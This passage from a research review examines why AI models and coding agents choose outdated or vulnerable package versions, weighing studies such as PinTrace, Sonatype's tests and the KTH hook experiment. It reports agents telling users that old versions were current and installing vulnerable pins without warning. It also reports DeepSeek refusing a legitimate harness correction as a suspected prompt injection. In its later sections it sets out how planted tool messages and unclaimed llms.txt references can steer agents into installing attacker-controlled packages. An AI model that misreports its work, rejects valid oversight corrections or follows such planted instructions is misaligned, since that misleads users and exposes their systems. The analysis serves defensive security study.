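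Other evidence suggests that Kimi-K2.5's real cutoff is later than April 2024. In the same study, its predecessor, Kimi K2, did well on news questions up to January 2025. If Kimi-K2.5's knowledge reaches at least as far, its lag is at least 18 months, twice the published figure.

Qwen3.5-397B, by contrast, probably gives a cutoff that is too late. Li and colleagues place its boundary at April 2025, nine months earlier than the model's own answer, which would cut its lag from 31 months to 22. According to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), the provider's standard prompt gives recent Qwen models a 2026 cutoff, so the model may simply be repeating its instructions. The April 2025 estimate is also uncertain, because it rests on financial facts and a smaller model from the same family had a boundary of December 2025, though the smaller model's estimate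 shifted a lot when the researchers resampled the questions.

With these two corrections, the lags in the table range from about 16 to 22 months, instead of nine to 31. The typical recalled version is still well over a year older than the cutoff.

The corrections also weaken one of the paper's arguments. Wang and colleagues give Qwen3.5-397B a cutoff 13 months later than that of the two Qwen3 models, but find that it recalls versions only one to three months newer. They take this as a sign that fresher training data has little effect on version choice. If Qwen3.5-397B's real cutoff is April 2025 and the Qwen3 date is right, its training data is only about four months fresher, which makes a gain of one to three months much less surprising.

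Official dates can be ambiguous too. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of August 2025 and a training data cutoff of January 2026. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives only August 2025, while PinTrace uses May 2025. The lag for the same answers changes by up to eight months depending on which date is used.

### Most of the flaws were public before the cutoff

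Most of the flaws in the vulnerable versions that models recommend were public before the models' cutoffs, which suggests that the cutoff is not the main reason for these recommendations. Wang and colleagues counted each CVE once for every model that had chosen an affected version, and in 81.8% of these pairs the CVE was public before the model's cutoff. The share ranged from 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 91% for Qwen3.5-397B.

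Requests 2.31.0 shows how the count works. Two of its three flaws were public in February 2026, when the researchers copied the vulnerability database. GPT-5.4's cutoff falls after both became public, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's falls after only the first did. If both models write 2.31.0, there are four pairs of model and flaw, and in three of them the flaw counts as public before the model's cutoff.

The training data could therefore have included a warning in most cases, and the models still wrote the affected version. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to connect a version number with its CVE record while writing. This is plausible because the two appear in different places. A manifest with `requests==2.31.0` contains no warning, and every page from the year in which 2.31.0 was the newest release predates its first published flaw. The advisory is on a different page and may say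 only that versions before 2.32.0 are affected. To use it, a model would have to recall it when writing the version number and work out that 2.31.0 falls in that range. The advisory does not make `2.31.0` a less likely continuation of `requests==`. In the researchers' tests, simply telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions had little effect.

The 81.8% is imprecise. It depends on the same doubtful cutoffs, so an April 2025 cutoff would lower the share for Qwen3.5-397B, and a later cutoff would raise it for Kimi-K2.5. It may also include versions that no model wrote, because the security analysis treated a package without a version number as the newest release of February 2026. A flaw that became public a month before a cutoff may also hardly appear in the training data. However, some of the flaws date back to 2007 and 2008, and most of the others were public well before the cutoff.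 Moderate errors in the cutoff dates would therefore probably not reverse the result.

This limits what retraining can achieve. It adds the latest advisories to the training data, but the old manifests usually stay there as well.

### Version numbers from after the cutoff

Eight of the ten models sometimes wrote versions released after their listed cutoffs. The most widespread was numpy 2.2.5, released in April 2025. Six models wrote it, although their listed cutoffs fall between April 2024 and January 2025. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can't have learned this version number and must have extrapolated it from earlier ones.

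In the comment format, models invented 2,757 version numbers that look right for the package but match no published release. Many packages number their releases in a regular way, so a model that has seen 2.2.3 and 2.2.4 could easily produce 2.2.5.

The case of numpy 2.2.5 is weaker than it seems, because it again depends on the listed cutoffs. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a stated cutoff is only a guideline and that only the release date firmly limits what a model's training data could contain. In their example, GPT-4o, which has an official cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues add that the model might have guessed, since newspapers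 were already discussing a November visit in October.

Five of the six models that wrote numpy 2.2.5 came out between July 2025 and February 2026, so their training data may well have mentioned it. Kimi-K2.5 had the most "future" versions, with 95, and its listed cutoff is probably at least nine months too early. Memory would also be a simpler explanation than guessing for why six models wrote the same version number. Llama 4 Scout is the most likely to have guessed, because Meta released it on 5 April 2025, too early for its training data to have covered a numpy version released that month.

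## How often do models and agents choose versions with known vulnerabilities?

Estimates range from about 2% to 100%, mainly because researchers have measured different things. In the PinTrace experiment, Wang and colleagues had models write version numbers from memory. Singla, Amusuo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates*, counted the versions that agents and people added to real projects. *From Guesswork to Grounded* covers GPT-5's advice on upgrading existing dependencies. It was published by Sonatype, which sells tools for that job. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, gave coding agents projects that already pinned vulnerable versions.

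| Study | Where the version came from | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, comment format | The model's memory, with a version requested beside every import | Tasks with at least one known-vulnerable version | 36.7–55.7%, depending on the model |
| Wang and colleagues, manifest format | The model's memory, or the newest release if it gave no version | Tasks with at least one known-vulnerable version | 21.8–44.3%, depending on the model |
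| Singla and colleagues | An agent's change to a real project | Added or updated dependencies that were known-vulnerable | 2.46% (people: 1.64%) |
| Sonatype | GPT-5's upgrade advice | Recommended versions that do not exist | 27.76% |
| Sonatype | GPT-5's upgrade advice | Components that the advice made less secure | 345 of 36,870 (0.9%) |
| Bagmar and Saraf | A pin already in the project | Runs in which the agent installed the vulnerable version | 270 of 270 |

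### Versions written from memory

In PinTrace's comment format, the share of exposed tasks ranged from 36.7% for Qwen3-30B to 55.7% for Kimi-K2.5. The large commercial models were in between, with GPT-5.4 at 46.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 50.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50.7%. Nearly 30% of Kimi-K2.5's exposed tasks included two or more vulnerable packages.

Every package in PinTrace has at least one published vulnerability. This is a sensible way to compare models, because packages without one could never produce a positive result. But a typical project also uses many packages with no reported flaws, so its share of vulnerable versions should be lower than these rates.

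Between 63% and 75% of the vulnerable versions were rated "high" or "critical" in severity, compared with 29% of all the Python flaws in the OSV database. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that models favour versions with especially severe flaws. But the OSV figure counts individual flaws, and one version can have several. If the researchers rated each version by its worst flaw, which seems likely, a version with three flaws picked at random from OSV's Python entries would have a 64% chance of such a rating, and one with four would have a 74% chance. The models' results are therefore about what one would expect from old versions with a few ordinary flaws each.

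The vulnerable choices were also concentrated on a few releases. Wang and colleagues counted 6,378 of them across 1,289 package versions, and the ten most common versions made up 26%. Each of the top five, which included requests 2.31.0, was chosen by at least nine of the ten models, so switching to another model would not have avoided them.

### Versions that no model wrote

The most common "vulnerable choice" was version 6.0.1 of Django, a popular Python package for building websites. It appears 400 times in the comment-format results, across all ten models. But that version was released on 6 January 2026 (Django, 2026), and nine of the ten models have listed training cutoffs of August 2025 or earlier.

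The number comes from how PinTrace counts a package without a version, which is as the newest release of February 2026. Other results confirm that the models did not write most of these version numbers. GPT-5.4 wrote no version from after its cutoff, yet Django 6.0.1 appears in its results. If all ten models had written Django 6.0.1, it would have been the most widespread version from after the cutoffs, but that was numpy 2.2.5, which six models wrote.

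The release list and the vulnerability list also seem to come from different dates. On 3 February 2026, Django announced six flaws and released version 6.0.2 to fix them. A release list ending at 6.0.1 must predate that announcement, while a vulnerability list that includes the flaws in 6.0.1 must come from that day or later. Wang and colleagues date both lists only to February 2026.

An installer given the bare name `django` in January would have fetched 6.0.1, before any of the six flaws was public. From 3 February it would have fetched 6.0.2, which fixes them. Almost nobody who left out the version number would have received a release with flaws that were already public, so most of the 400 "vulnerable choices" are probably an artefact of the two dates.

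Flask 3.1.2, another web package release among the five most common vulnerable choices, may have entered the count in the same way. OSV's *CVE-2026-27205* (2026), published on 21 February 2026, describes a low-severity flaw in versions up to and including 3.1.2. A developer who chose 3.1.2 in January would not have been choosing a version with a known vulnerability.

In the published totals for the manifest format, GPT-5.4 gave a version for only 6.45% of its 2,728 package mentions, or about 176, yet 281 of its 1,000 tasks counted as exposed. Even if all 176 versions were vulnerable and each was in a different task, the other 105 exposed tasks would contain no vulnerable version that GPT-5.4 wrote and would count only because of the rule. If about 41% of the 176 were vulnerable, as in the comment format, the rule would account for about three quarters of the exposed tasks.

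The manifest results therefore don't reliably show what models learned in training, at least for models that usually omit version numbers. Qwen3-30B, which had the highest exposure in this format (44.3%), gave a version for 59% of its package mentions, so its result depends less on the rule for mentions without one.

The rule affects the comment-format results much less. GPT-5.4 left out the version for only about 115 of its 2,387 package mentions, so the rule can explain at most 115 of its 462 exposed tasks. In at least 347 tasks, or 34.7% of the total, GPT-5.4 itself wrote a vulnerable version. The same calculation gives a minimum of 31% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Qwen3.5-397B. When a prompt calls for version numbers, these models give at least one vulnerable version in roughly a third or more of PinTrace's tasks.

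### Versions in real projects

Singla and colleagues at Purdue University studied pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Their data, from 2,807 GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars, included 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents (Copilot, Devin, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code) and 6,618 by people. They compared each manifest before and after the pull request and found 117,062 added, removed or updated dependencies.

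For each added or updated version, the researchers searched for vulnerabilities published before the pull request. This test is stricter and fairer than PinTrace's because it counts only vulnerabilities that the agent or developer could have looked up at the time.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable when chosen | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
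| Share of their flaws rated critical | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Vulnerable choices that need a new major version to fix | 340 (36.8%) | 85 (12.9%) |
| Vulnerable dependencies removed or fixed | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net change in vulnerable dependencies | 98 more | 1,316 fewer |

Agents chose a version with known vulnerabilities about 25 times per 1,000 dependencies, compared with 16 times for people. The vulnerable versions agents chose had more flaws on average (2.6, compared with 2.0), but a smaller share of those flaws were critical.

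The clearest sign of outdated knowledge is the number of choices that need a new major version to fix. We would expect an agent that recalls old version numbers to pick releases from old series that no longer receive fixes, where a small update won't help. But an agent might also copy a version from elsewhere in an old project, choose one that works with the existing code, or use one the user asked for. Singla and colleagues did not test why agents chose these versions, so their results don't establish how many of the 924 choices came from memory.

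The study's difference in net effect is weak evidence about how well agents choose versions. The two groups are 1,414 dependencies apart, of which 1,149 (81%) come from people fixing a larger number of vulnerable dependencies and 265 from agents introducing more. Whether someone fixes an old dependency depends heavily on the task. A developer clearing a list of security warnings will fix many of them, while an agent told to add a button may fix none.

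Singla and colleagues recognize this problem and treat the human results as background rather than a direct comparison. The median pull request was about the same length in both groups, but a quarter of the human pull requests added at least 534 lines, compared with 254 for agents. Different tasks could also explain part of the difference in vulnerable choices, 2.46% against 1.64%.

The agents in the study date from 2025. Copilot and Devin made 63% of the agents' dependency changes and Claude Code only 2.7%, so the results may not apply to newer agents or to a different mix of products. The researchers also read versions from manifests, where an entry may be a range that starts at a vulnerable version but still allows the installer to install a fixed one.

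The team later retitled the paper *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*. A benchmark with the same tasks for agents and people would remove the biggest doubt about the comparison between them.

### Why the rates in real projects are so much lower

PinTrace's headline numbers count tasks, and a task with several packages has several chances to include a vulnerable one. Counting packages instead makes the comparison with real projects fairer. In the comment format, 33% to 46% of PinTrace's package versions were vulnerable, which is still 13 to 19 times the 2.46% for agents' pull requests.

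The choice of packages could account for much of this gap. Suppose 6% of the packages agents added had a history of flaws, and agents picked vulnerable versions for 40% of those and none of the others. The overall rate would then be about 2.4%. This is only an illustration, because Singla and colleagues do not report what share of the added packages had such a history, but the high rate in PinTrace and the low rate on GitHub can both be right.

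Agents also have more options than the models in PinTrace's comment format. They can write an open range or let a packaging tool fill in the newest version, as the agents tested by Sharma and colleagues often did with Python packages. The studies also cover different registries. PinTrace uses only Python packages, while 72% of the changes in the GitHub data involve npm.

Some of the gap may come from how Singla and colleagues counted. They treated any manifest they could not read reliably as unchanged, which probably lowered the vulnerability rates for both groups.

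PinTrace is better evidence of what models write from memory, while the GitHub data is better evidence of how often vulnerable versions reach real projects.

### Upgrade advice without a registry

A model may also have to replace an old version of a dependency. Sonatype asked GPT-5 to recommend a version for each of 36,870 direct dependencies from enterprise applications, drawn from four registries including npm and PyPI. GPT-5 had no access to current registry data and returned a version number, a confidence level and a short reason for each.

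Of the recommended versions, 27.76% did not exist. An installer would normally reject them, so most of these errors would waste time without creating a vulnerability. GPT-5's stated confidence helped predict these errors. The model named a nonexistent version in 1.7% of its high-confidence answers, 19% of its medium-confidence answers and 47% of its low-confidence answers. But it was highly confident in fewer than 4% of cases.

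GPT-5's advice made 345 components, slightly less than 1%, less secure. In some of these cases, the recommended version had more flaws than the one it replaced. On average, the advice still raised Sonatype's security score for the applications by 120%, while always choosing the newest release raised it by 267%. The score is Sonatype's own, so the exact percentages mean little outside the study, but GPT-5's recommendations appear to have been better than making no change and worse than always choosing the newest release.

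Sonatype argues against always choosing the newest release because new releases can break existing code. It estimates that moving every dependency to its newest release would take 314 developer hours per application. This estimate is less relevant when an agent starts a new project, which has much less existing code to break.

A few of GPT-5's recommendations were actively harmful. It suggested color 5.0.1 and color-string 2.1.1, two releases from the September 2025 attack that also compromised chalk and debug. It also suggested sweetalert2 11.21.2, which shows a political banner on Russian websites to people whose browsers are set to Russian.

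According to Sonatype, the September attack happened after GPT-5's training data ended, so the hijacked releases can't have been in that data. GPT-5 probably generated the next version number in the series, as models in PinTrace seem to have done. This is dangerous because an attacker who wants a release to look like an ordinary bug fix also uses the next number. However, npm removed the hijacked releases within hours, so an agent that followed GPT-5's advice later would most likely have seen an error.

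Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. The share of invented versions fell from about one in four to about one in 16 for the best model. Over the same period, the share of answers that recommended keeping the current version rose from about 17% to 33%.

When models recommended keeping the current version, that version had no known flaw in 93% to 95% of cases. But the most cautious models left 800 to 900 "high" or "critical" flaws in place this way. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro advised keeping the same 356 components that had such flaws.

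In one example from Sonatype, four models advised keeping a version of Next.js, a package for building websites, even though that version let attackers run code on a server without logging in and fixed versions were available. However, Sonatype checked the answers against vulnerability data from February 2026, so some of the flaws may have become public after a model's training data ended. In those cases, the knowledge cutoff would fully explain the mistake.

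Sonatype sells live dependency data and concludes that models need it, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It also uses its own severity ratings to measure security, and its totals are hard to reconcile. It reports in one passage that the newest models' advice leaves about 4,100 to 4,200 "high" or "critical" flaws, but in another it gives a range of 10,830 to 14,325 across all models. The count of nonexistent versions is more reliable because anyone can check a version number against a public registry.

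### Vulnerable pins already in a project

Bagmar and Saraf tested what agents do when someone else has already chosen a vulnerable version. They built small Python projects whose `requirements.txt` pinned a package to a version with a published CVE, and the instructions didn't draw attention to the pin. The test covered ten widely used packages, including cryptography 41.0.3, the version that Wang and colleagues use as an example of a model's bad choice.

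The user made an ordinary request for the agent to read the project files, install all the dependencies and check that the main module could be imported. The researchers first confirmed that each pinned version installed and ran on recent versions of Python, so that no compatibility problem would force the agent to upgrade.

A June 2026 test covered nine combinations of harness and model, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Each combination handled each of ten packages three times. The agent installed the vulnerable version in all 270 runs.

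Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model that mentioned the flaw, and it did so only after installing the package. It gave a warning in 28 of 30 runs with Claude Code and 15 of 30 with GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. The other 227 of the 270 total runs (84%) ended with no warning.

The 100% installation rate is less serious than it sounds, because the user asked for the project's dependencies and the project specified those exact versions. An agent that installed other versions without telling the user might have broken the project or overridden a deliberate choice. The lack of a warning is the bigger problem, because the user had no reason to suspect that the pinned versions were vulnerable.

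This test measures inherited staleness, where the old version comes from the project rather than the model's memory, so a later knowledge cutoff would not have changed the pins. The flaws were old enough for the models to know about, since their CVE numbers date from 2020 to 2024. Claude Opus 4.8 could identify them, as its warnings show, but in these runs it did so too late to prevent the installation.

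The test doesn't measure how often agents encounter vulnerable pins. They probably encounter them regularly in existing software, where outdated dependencies are common. An agent that follows existing pins would leave those vulnerabilities in place even if it always chose safe versions for new packages.

### Was a safe version available?

Two studies seem to disagree about how easy it is to fix a vulnerable choice. In PinTrace, Wang and colleagues found that only 63 of the 1,289 vulnerable package versions had an alternative with no known CVE in the same major version. They conclude that a small update would not be enough for the other 95%. Singla and colleagues found that 87% of agents' vulnerable choices on GitHub had a patched version available.

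Part of the difference is that Singla and colleagues counted patches in any major version. Of the roughly 800 vulnerable agent choices with a patch, 340 needed a new major version. The other 460 or so did not, and they make up half of all the vulnerable choices, still far more than PinTrace's 5%.

PinTrace also sets a higher standard, since the alternative must have no known CVE, so a single minor flaw can rule out a whole series of releases. For example, the low-severity Flask flaw from February 2026 affects 3.1.2 and everything before it, so none of those releases counts as a safe alternative. The 87% on GitHub refers to patches listed for the flaws the researchers found, and a patched release may still contain a different flaw.

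The date mismatch would widen the gap further. On 3 February 2026, Django fixed the same group of flaws in versions 6.0.2, 5.2.11 and 4.2.28. If PinTrace's release list ended before that day but its vulnerability list did not, PinTrace would find no safe release in any of those three major versions. Every vulnerable Django version from 4.0 onwards would then count as having no nearby fix, although Django had published one.

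Another result from PinTrace suggests that 95% is too high. Wang and colleagues looked for the safest release of each package, in any major version, and found one without a known CVE for 91% of packages. Some packages have stayed on the same major version for years, so moving to a safe release of those is likely to take only a small update. For example, in February 2026, a project on Requests 2.31.0 could have moved to 2.32.4, which fixed both flaws that were public at the time.

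Each package version also counts only once in the 95%, however often models chose it, so Requests 2.31.0 has no more weight than an obscure release that one model chose once. The share of models' choices with a nearby fix could be quite different.

The GitHub figures are the better guide to what an agent could have done. A patch existed for most of the vulnerable versions that agents chose, but fixing more than a third of those choices required upgrading to a new major version, which can mean rewriting code in an existing project. An agent adding a package for the first time could have started with the newer major version if it knew how to use it.

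## Does an agent that can look up current versions still use old ones?

Agents that can look up current versions still use old ones, but mostly when they have to type the version number themselves. In the KTH study, Sharma and colleagues gave two coding agents small programming tasks and let them query registries and run packaging tools. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a stale version in 29% of the valid runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Nearly nine in ten of those stale runs involved GitHub Actions or Java. Neither agent wrote a stale version for the Python and JavaScript packages tested.

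### The KTH tasks and results

The researchers started with the ten most downloaded packages in each of six ecosystems. For each package, a coding agent wrote a one-line request that asked only for a feature the package would suit, and the researchers checked the wording by hand. For example, the numpy request asks for a new Python project that does heavy matrix calculations. The agent under test decides whether to use numpy and which version.

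Each agent attempted all 60 tasks three times, Opus in the Claude Code harness and DeepSeek in OpenCode. The researchers excluded one run that timed out and the runs in which the agent never declared the package in question, which left 146 of 180 runs for Opus and 139 of 180 for DeepSeek. They judged staleness against the newest releases as of 2 October 2026.

| Ecosystem | How the agents usually set the version | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
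|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | Typed from memory | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | Typed, sometimes after a lookup | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | `go get` | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | `cargo add` | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| PyPI (Python) | `uv add` or an open range | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | `npm install` | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

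Without GitHub Actions, the rates fall to about 10% for Opus (12 of 116) and 22% for DeepSeek (24 of 109). Excluding Maven as well lowers them to 7% and 6%, so almost all of the difference between the two agents comes from Java. The overall percentages depend heavily on the mix of tasks. A Python developer might see almost no stale versions from either agent, while a Java developer using DeepSeek might see them in most new projects.

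Opus had 14 stale runs in each of the three repetitions, and DeepSeek had 18, 19 and 17, so stale versions seem to come from particular tasks more than from occasional slips. The runs are therefore not independent. The zero for npm comes from only a handful of tasks, because in most npm runs the agents never declared the package. Many of npm's most downloaded packages are tiny helpers, and the agents probably replaced them with a few lines of their own code.

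The study also counts each run only once, for the package the task is about, even though one DeepSeek run with the KTH hook switched on had four outdated entries in a single build file. The study did not check whether any of the outdated versions had published security flaws, so its percentages measure only how often agents choose old versions.

### Commands and typed numbers

When an agent runs `uv add requests`, the packaging tool uv queries PyPI for the available releases and writes the newest suitable one into the manifest. The model supplies only the package name. The usual commands for npm, Cargo and Go do the same. The model still has to produce the right command, but commands change far more slowly than version numbers, so `npm install` still works even if the model learned it from old training data.

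GitHub Actions has no such command. Developers describe a build in a workflow file, with lines such as `uses: actions/checkout@v4`. That line fetches an action, a small published program that copies the project's code onto the build machine. Both agents wrote these lines without looking anything up. The newest release of `actions/checkout` was 7.0.1, so v4 was three major versions behind. By convention, though, the maintainers point the v4 label at their newest 4.x release, so a workflow that uses it still receives any fixes they add to that series.

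The stale Cargo runs had the same cause. The agents typed a version when they could have run `cargo add`.

An earlier pilot by KTH, with registry data from 28 July 2026, shows the same contrast within one agent. Claude Code received 20 short prompts to set up or extend projects. In nine cases, including all five Java cases, it wrote an outdated exact version. In the three cases where it ran `npm install`, it got the newest release.

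Some of the old pins in the pilot also had published flaws. Claude Code pinned requests 2.32.3 in one project and 2.31.0 in another, and both versions have the `.netrc` flaw. It also pinned Flask 3.0.3, which has the low-severity flaw that became public in February 2026.

Typed ranges can be stale too. Claude Code wrote `^18.3.1` for React, a JavaScript package for building interfaces, when the newest release was 19.2.8, and `pandas>=2.2,<3` when pandas had reached 3.0.5. Both ranges stop at the major version the model learned in training. The KTH write-up treats a third range, `numpy>=1.26,<2.0`, as harmless, but numpy 2.2.5 came out in April 2025, so this range also excludes the newest release. Counting all three, 12 of the 20 cases were stale.

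All five `requirements.txt` cases in the pilot were stale, but none of the 44 valid Python runs in the later study were. The difference probably comes from how the agents set the version, since neither `uv add` nor an open range requires a model to know the newest release.

### Container images and runtimes

Developers also type version numbers for container images and runtimes. A container is a packaged environment for running a program, and the file that describes it often starts with a line such as `FROM python:3.11`, which selects a version of Python (the project's runtime) and of the system software around it. Sharma and colleagues leave testing container images to future work. An agent can write this line from memory, just as it can write `actions/checkout@v4`, so stale versions are likely to be common here too. But the rate may be lower than the 100% for GitHub Actions, because an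 agent can often check which runtime is already on the machine.

An old runtime can also lead to old packages, because new releases often require a recent runtime. Both agents in the KTH study chose version 0.24 of a package of Go tools because later releases needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. Sharma and colleagues also warn that an installer may pick an old release from an open version range when the local runtime doesn't support the latest one. An agent that writes an old Python version into a container file could therefore end up with an old package even if it runs the right command, `uv add`, inside the container.

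### How a lookup can fail

Java has a good public registry, Maven Central, but the agents in the study wrote the Java manifest by hand, so they got a current version only if they looked it up. Opus read the registry's list of releases in 24 of 30 runs. DeepSeek queried Maven Central in 14, mostly to find the version of the web framework Spring Boot, and wrote the versions of other packages from memory. In all three runs of one task, it used version 5.11.4 of the testing package JUnit Jupiter, when the newest was 6.1.3.

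DeepSeek's main problem in Java was probably failing to look up versions. Sharma and colleagues describe only three runs in which it looked up a version and still wrote an old one.

In two of those runs, DeepSeek queried search.maven.org, a search service with an outdated index. The service listed old releases of Spring Boot and of Lombok, a package that generates routine Java code, as the newest. This failure is hard for an agent to notice because the service returns a real version number and no error. Opus avoided it by reading the release list directly.

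In the third run, DeepSeek saw that the newest release of MySQL's Java database driver was 26.7.0 but kept 9.7.0 "for predictability". The maintainers had just changed their numbering, and 26.7.0 was the first release under the new scheme. If 9.7.0 was the last release under the old one, the two are only one release apart, even though the jump from 9 to 26 looks like 17 major versions of breaking changes. The paper calls 9.7.0 "very stale", but the version numbers alone are not enough to show that. DeepSeek's reason was still weak, because it did not test whether the new driver worked.

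Even a command that normally fetches the newest release can return an old one. Microsoft (2026) describes a case with npx, which downloads and runs an npm package in one step. Developers and agents often use npx to generate the starting files of a new project, usually without specifying a version. Since mid-2024, npm has preferred releases that declare support for the installed version of Node, the JavaScript runtime, over the release that the maintainers have labelled `latest`. Very old releases often declare no requirements, so npm treats them as compatible with any version of Node. If the newest release needs a newer Node than the machine has, npx may run a release from years ago. In Microsoft's example, the agent produces a project with a structure from 2020, and no error appears.

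The label can also be out of date. For *Coding Agents Keep Installing the Old Version of Your Library* (2026), Koniukhova gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini tasks involving 20 libraries that had changed during 2026, most of them with a new major version, a new name or a removed function. For nine libraries, the registry installed the new version automatically. For the other 11, an agent could go wrong because the label still pointed to the old package, the user's request contained the old name, or the new package still included the old interface.

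With those 11 libraries, the agents ended up on the current version in 32 of 66 runs, although every task asked for "the current" one. Results ranged from all six runs for the video player Video.js to none for Hedera or LadybugDB. The old version usually ran without trouble, and the agent told the user that it was current.

Koniukhova chose libraries that had recently changed, so 48% is not a typical success rate for agents. The test does show that a registry lookup can return the newest release under a package's old name without showing that the maintainers now publish under a new one. An agent needs another source to find the new name. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) explains that older material dominates the training data for tools too, so the agent's memory is likely to favour the old name.

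### Deliberate compatibility choices

Some of the stale versions in the KTH study were not mistakes. For the Kotlin project that had to run on Java 7, both agents usually picked Kotlin 1.5.32 or 1.6.21. DeepSeek chose its version by building the project with older and older Kotlin releases until one worked. The Go tools package is a similar case.

Sharma and colleagues don't report how many stale choices were deliberate, but their table allows a rough estimate. Each agent had one stale Go run in each repetition, which is consistent with all three coming from the same task, presumably the one with the tools package. If those three runs and all three Kotlin runs were deliberate, they would account for half of Opus's 12 stale runs outside GitHub Actions and a quarter of DeepSeek's 24. Excluding them would leave stale rates of about 5% for Opus and 17% for DeepSeek. These are low estimates, because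 the agents chose an old Kotlin version in most runs but not necessarily all.

The Kotlin case is more convincing than the Go case because the project's requirement came with the task, so an agent that ignored it would have failed the user. The old version of Go just happened to be installed on the machine, and upgrading it might have been the better choice. But upgrading would also have forced anyone else working on the project to upgrade, so an agent may reasonably leave that decision to the user, provided it mentions that the installed Go prevents it from using a newer version of a package.

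The database driver belongs in neither group. "Predictability" is a preference, and nothing in the task required the older release.

### When the right version looks like an attack

An agent can also distrust the correct version when it receives it. In the other half of the KTH experiment, the researchers repeated the tasks with a hook, a program that the harness runs before each write to a manifest. The hook blocked stale entries and told the agent which version to use, and nearly all the stale runs then ended on the newest release. But in nine of 30 GitHub Actions runs and two Maven runs, DeepSeek treated the message as a possible prompt injection, which is text planted by an attacker to make a model do something its user did not ask for.

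The hook had suggested releases that came out after DeepSeek's training data ended. In one run, DeepSeek doubted version 2.5.252 of the database package H2 because the number "doesn't sound real". In another, it concluded that version 7 of an action did not exist. A version number from after the cutoff would be missing from the training data whether it was real or invented, so its absence was no evidence against it.

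The caution itself is sensible, because agents read web pages, project files and error messages that strangers may have written. Bagmar and Saraf have shown that altered setup instructions can lead an agent to use the wrong registry or a vulnerable version. An attacker might write a message much like the hook's, telling the agent to replace a familiar version with an unfamiliar one.

DeepSeek had the most reason to doubt the hook's suggestions in GitHub Actions, where the hook gave a commit hash instead of a readable label such as v7. A commit hash is a long string of letters and digits that identifies one exact state of an action's code. A hash is safer than a label because nobody can later move it to different code. But it contains no recognisable version number, and the hash alone doesn't show whether it leads to the official release or to an attacker's copy.

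In some runs, DeepSeek resolved its doubts by comparing the hashes with the official tags on GitHub. They matched, so it accepted the change. The check took a little extra time and would also have caught a false hash. In two runs, DeepSeek never accepted the correction, and the old version stayed.

Opus received the same kinds of suggestions and never expressed suspicion. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to how the two harnesses present the message. Claude Code reports that a hook rejected the write, and its built-in instructions are to treat hook feedback as if it came from the user. OpenCode returns the same text as an error from the file-writing tool and doesn't mention the hook. DeepSeek therefore received an instruction from an unknown sender inside a tool's output, which is how a prompt injection usually arrives.

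This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly, because the model and the harness changed together. Opus may be less suspicious, or its training data may include more of these releases. Running DeepSeek with a clear label on the hook's messages would separate these explanations.

A label of this kind also creates a risk, because it gives the hook's output the user's authority. A hook that copied a package's description or release notes into its message could give a stranger's instructions that same authority, so the hook must not pass along text that outsiders control. The KTH hook leaves little room for an attacker because its messages consist of fixed wording, package names and version information.

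### When the official documentation is wrong

An agent can replace outdated memory by reading a vendor's own documentation, but documentation goes out of date as well. A growing number of websites publish a file called `llms.txt`, which Jeremy Howard proposed in 2024 as a short guide for language models and agents. It contains a title, a summary and annotated links to the site's important pages, and on software sites it may include installation commands. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files and found that a plugin had produced two thirds of them.

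In August 2026, the security researcher Alon Hertz reported that some llms.txt files sent agents to packages and web domains that nobody owned. *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site, says that Hertz started from about 15,000 companies and collected 8,565 files from 6,214 working domains. The files' installation and setup instructions contained at least 237 references to package names, domains or subdomains that anyone could have claimed. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (2026) gives a slightly lower count of 8,265 files and says that the unclaimed references came from 120 sites. That is about 2% of the domains in the scan.

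Some of the references were once correct, but a company had since renamed or abandoned the package, or let a domain expire, without updating the file. Others were wrong from the start because they contained typing errors or names that a model had invented while writing the documentation. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* (2026), which credits the finding to a team called Pandex, adds that some referred to packages that did not exist yet.

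Hertz claimed some of the unregistered names and published harmless packages under them that sent a signal when installed. The first signal arrived within four minutes, from a network that Hertz identified as a Fortune 500 company's. A signal from a second such company followed within an hour, and TechRadar reports that a few dozen more came later.

A signal within minutes does not prove that an agent followed a company's documentation, because security companies automatically download and run many new packages to inspect them. A separate test with agents provides better evidence for that explanation. Hertz used two agent programs to give five combinations of model and settings a task that mentioned only a vendor's name. In some cases, the agents found the vendor's documentation without help and installed the unregistered package named there.

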